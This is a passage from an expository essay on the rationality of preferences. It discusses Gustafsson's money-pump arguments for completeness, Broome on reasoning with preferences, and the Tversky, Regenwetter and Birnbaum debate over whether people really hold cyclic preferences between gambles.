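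But showing that she *may* follow the policy isn't enough to defend incomplete preferences against Gustafsson. He argues that if a person's series of choices is irrational, but her beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. If she ignores the policy and loses £100, a defender of incomplete preferences has to say which choice was the mistake. To blame the second swap, the defender has to say that she was *required* to remember the bonus, which is harder to justify than saying that she was allowed to.

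The policy also has the uncomfortable result that Abraham, once halfway up the mountain, must carry on and sacrifice his son Isaac. Going home at that point is worse than never having left, an option he has already given up. The policy doesn't require him to act against his preferences, since he doesn't rank the sacrifice below going home, but he is no longer free to turn back. If he has come to prefer saving Isaac, he should presumably abandon the policy, because it makes sense only while his preferences stay the same.

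The policy may also gradually lead her to act as if her preferences had no gaps. Once the graduate has given up A-plus for B, she will always refuse to exchange B for A, just as she would if she preferred B. Someone who saw only her later choices might think her preferences were complete.

Completeness may be less demanding than it sounds. According to Gustafsson, a person only has to be disposed to rank any two options when she compares them, as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the answers. This answers the objection that nobody could hold a comparison of every pair of options in mind. But the graduate's preferences are still incomplete, because she has compared her two jobs at length and can't rank them.

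### Whether reasoning can repair a ranking

If transitivity is a requirement of rationality, we might expect people to be able to satisfy it by reasoning. Broome (2006) asks in *Reasoning with Preferences?* whether they can.

The tenant could reason *about* her preferences. She notices that she prefers A to B and B to C, believes that rationality requires her to prefer A to C, and concludes that she ought to. But this conclusion is a belief, and she may still prefer C to A, because people can't usually acquire a preference just by deciding they ought to have it.

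The tenant might instead reason *with* her preferences, as people reason with beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it rains, can conclude that the snow will melt by thinking about rain and snow, not about her own beliefs. To do the same with preferences, the tenant would need a way to express them to herself, perhaps "rather A than B, and rather B than C, so rather A than C". Whether this is real reasoning depends on whether such phrases can express a preference as a statement expresses a belief. If she instead thinks that A is *better* than B, she can certainly reason, but she is reasoning with beliefs about the flats.

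Even if reasoning with preferences is possible, she couldn't use it to break the cycle. She could conclude from her first two preferences that A ranks above C. But she could just as well conclude from her preferences for B over C and C over A that B ranks above A. Each pair of preferences gives her an argument against the third. She would have to look at the flats again and decide how much a view is worth to her.

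### Do people have cyclic preferences?

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people choices between pairs of gambles from this set:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
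| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so the difference in chances between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. He expected people to ignore that difference and choose the bigger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chances between a and e was obvious, so he expected people to choose e over a, which would make their preferences form a cycle.

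Tversky tested 18 students and selected eight who seemed inclined to have cyclic preferences between gambles. Each then chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over several weeks. People don't always make the same choice when offered the same pair, so he counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this measure, most of the eight had cyclic preferences. Because he had selected them for this tendency, the experiment doesn't show how common such preferences are.

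Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) challenged the measure in *Transitivity of Preferences*, arguing that a person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still produce cyclic majorities if the ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB, each a third of the time. They will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though each ranking is transitive.

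A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if a person always has some transitive ranking, the frequencies of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. In the example, the total is exactly 2. If someone made each choice 80 percent of the time, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices.

Regenwetter and his colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that much of the evidence for cycles was consistent with transitive preferences that vary. They also ran an updated version of the experiment with 18 participants, again asking about each pair 20 times. A mixture of transitive rankings fitted nearly all the results.

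Their test can miss real cycles, as Michael Birnbaum pointed out in a comment published the same year. Suppose someone's preferences follow the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A half the time, and the opposite cycle the other half. They will choose each option half the time in every pair, which looks like a mixture of transitive rankings even though their preferences are always cyclic. Birnbaum thought researchers should look at each person's whole pattern of answers within a single round of questions. He and Roman Gutierrez had done this in 2007 with gambles like Tversky's, and found that few people repeatedly gave cyclic answers.

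The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to infer preferences from inconsistent choices. Stable cycles of the type Tversky described seem to be uncommon, at least for these gambles. But people whose transitive rankings keep changing can still lose money to a money pump, like the tenant who changed her ranking on Wednesday, if each offer happens to come when they want to accept it.
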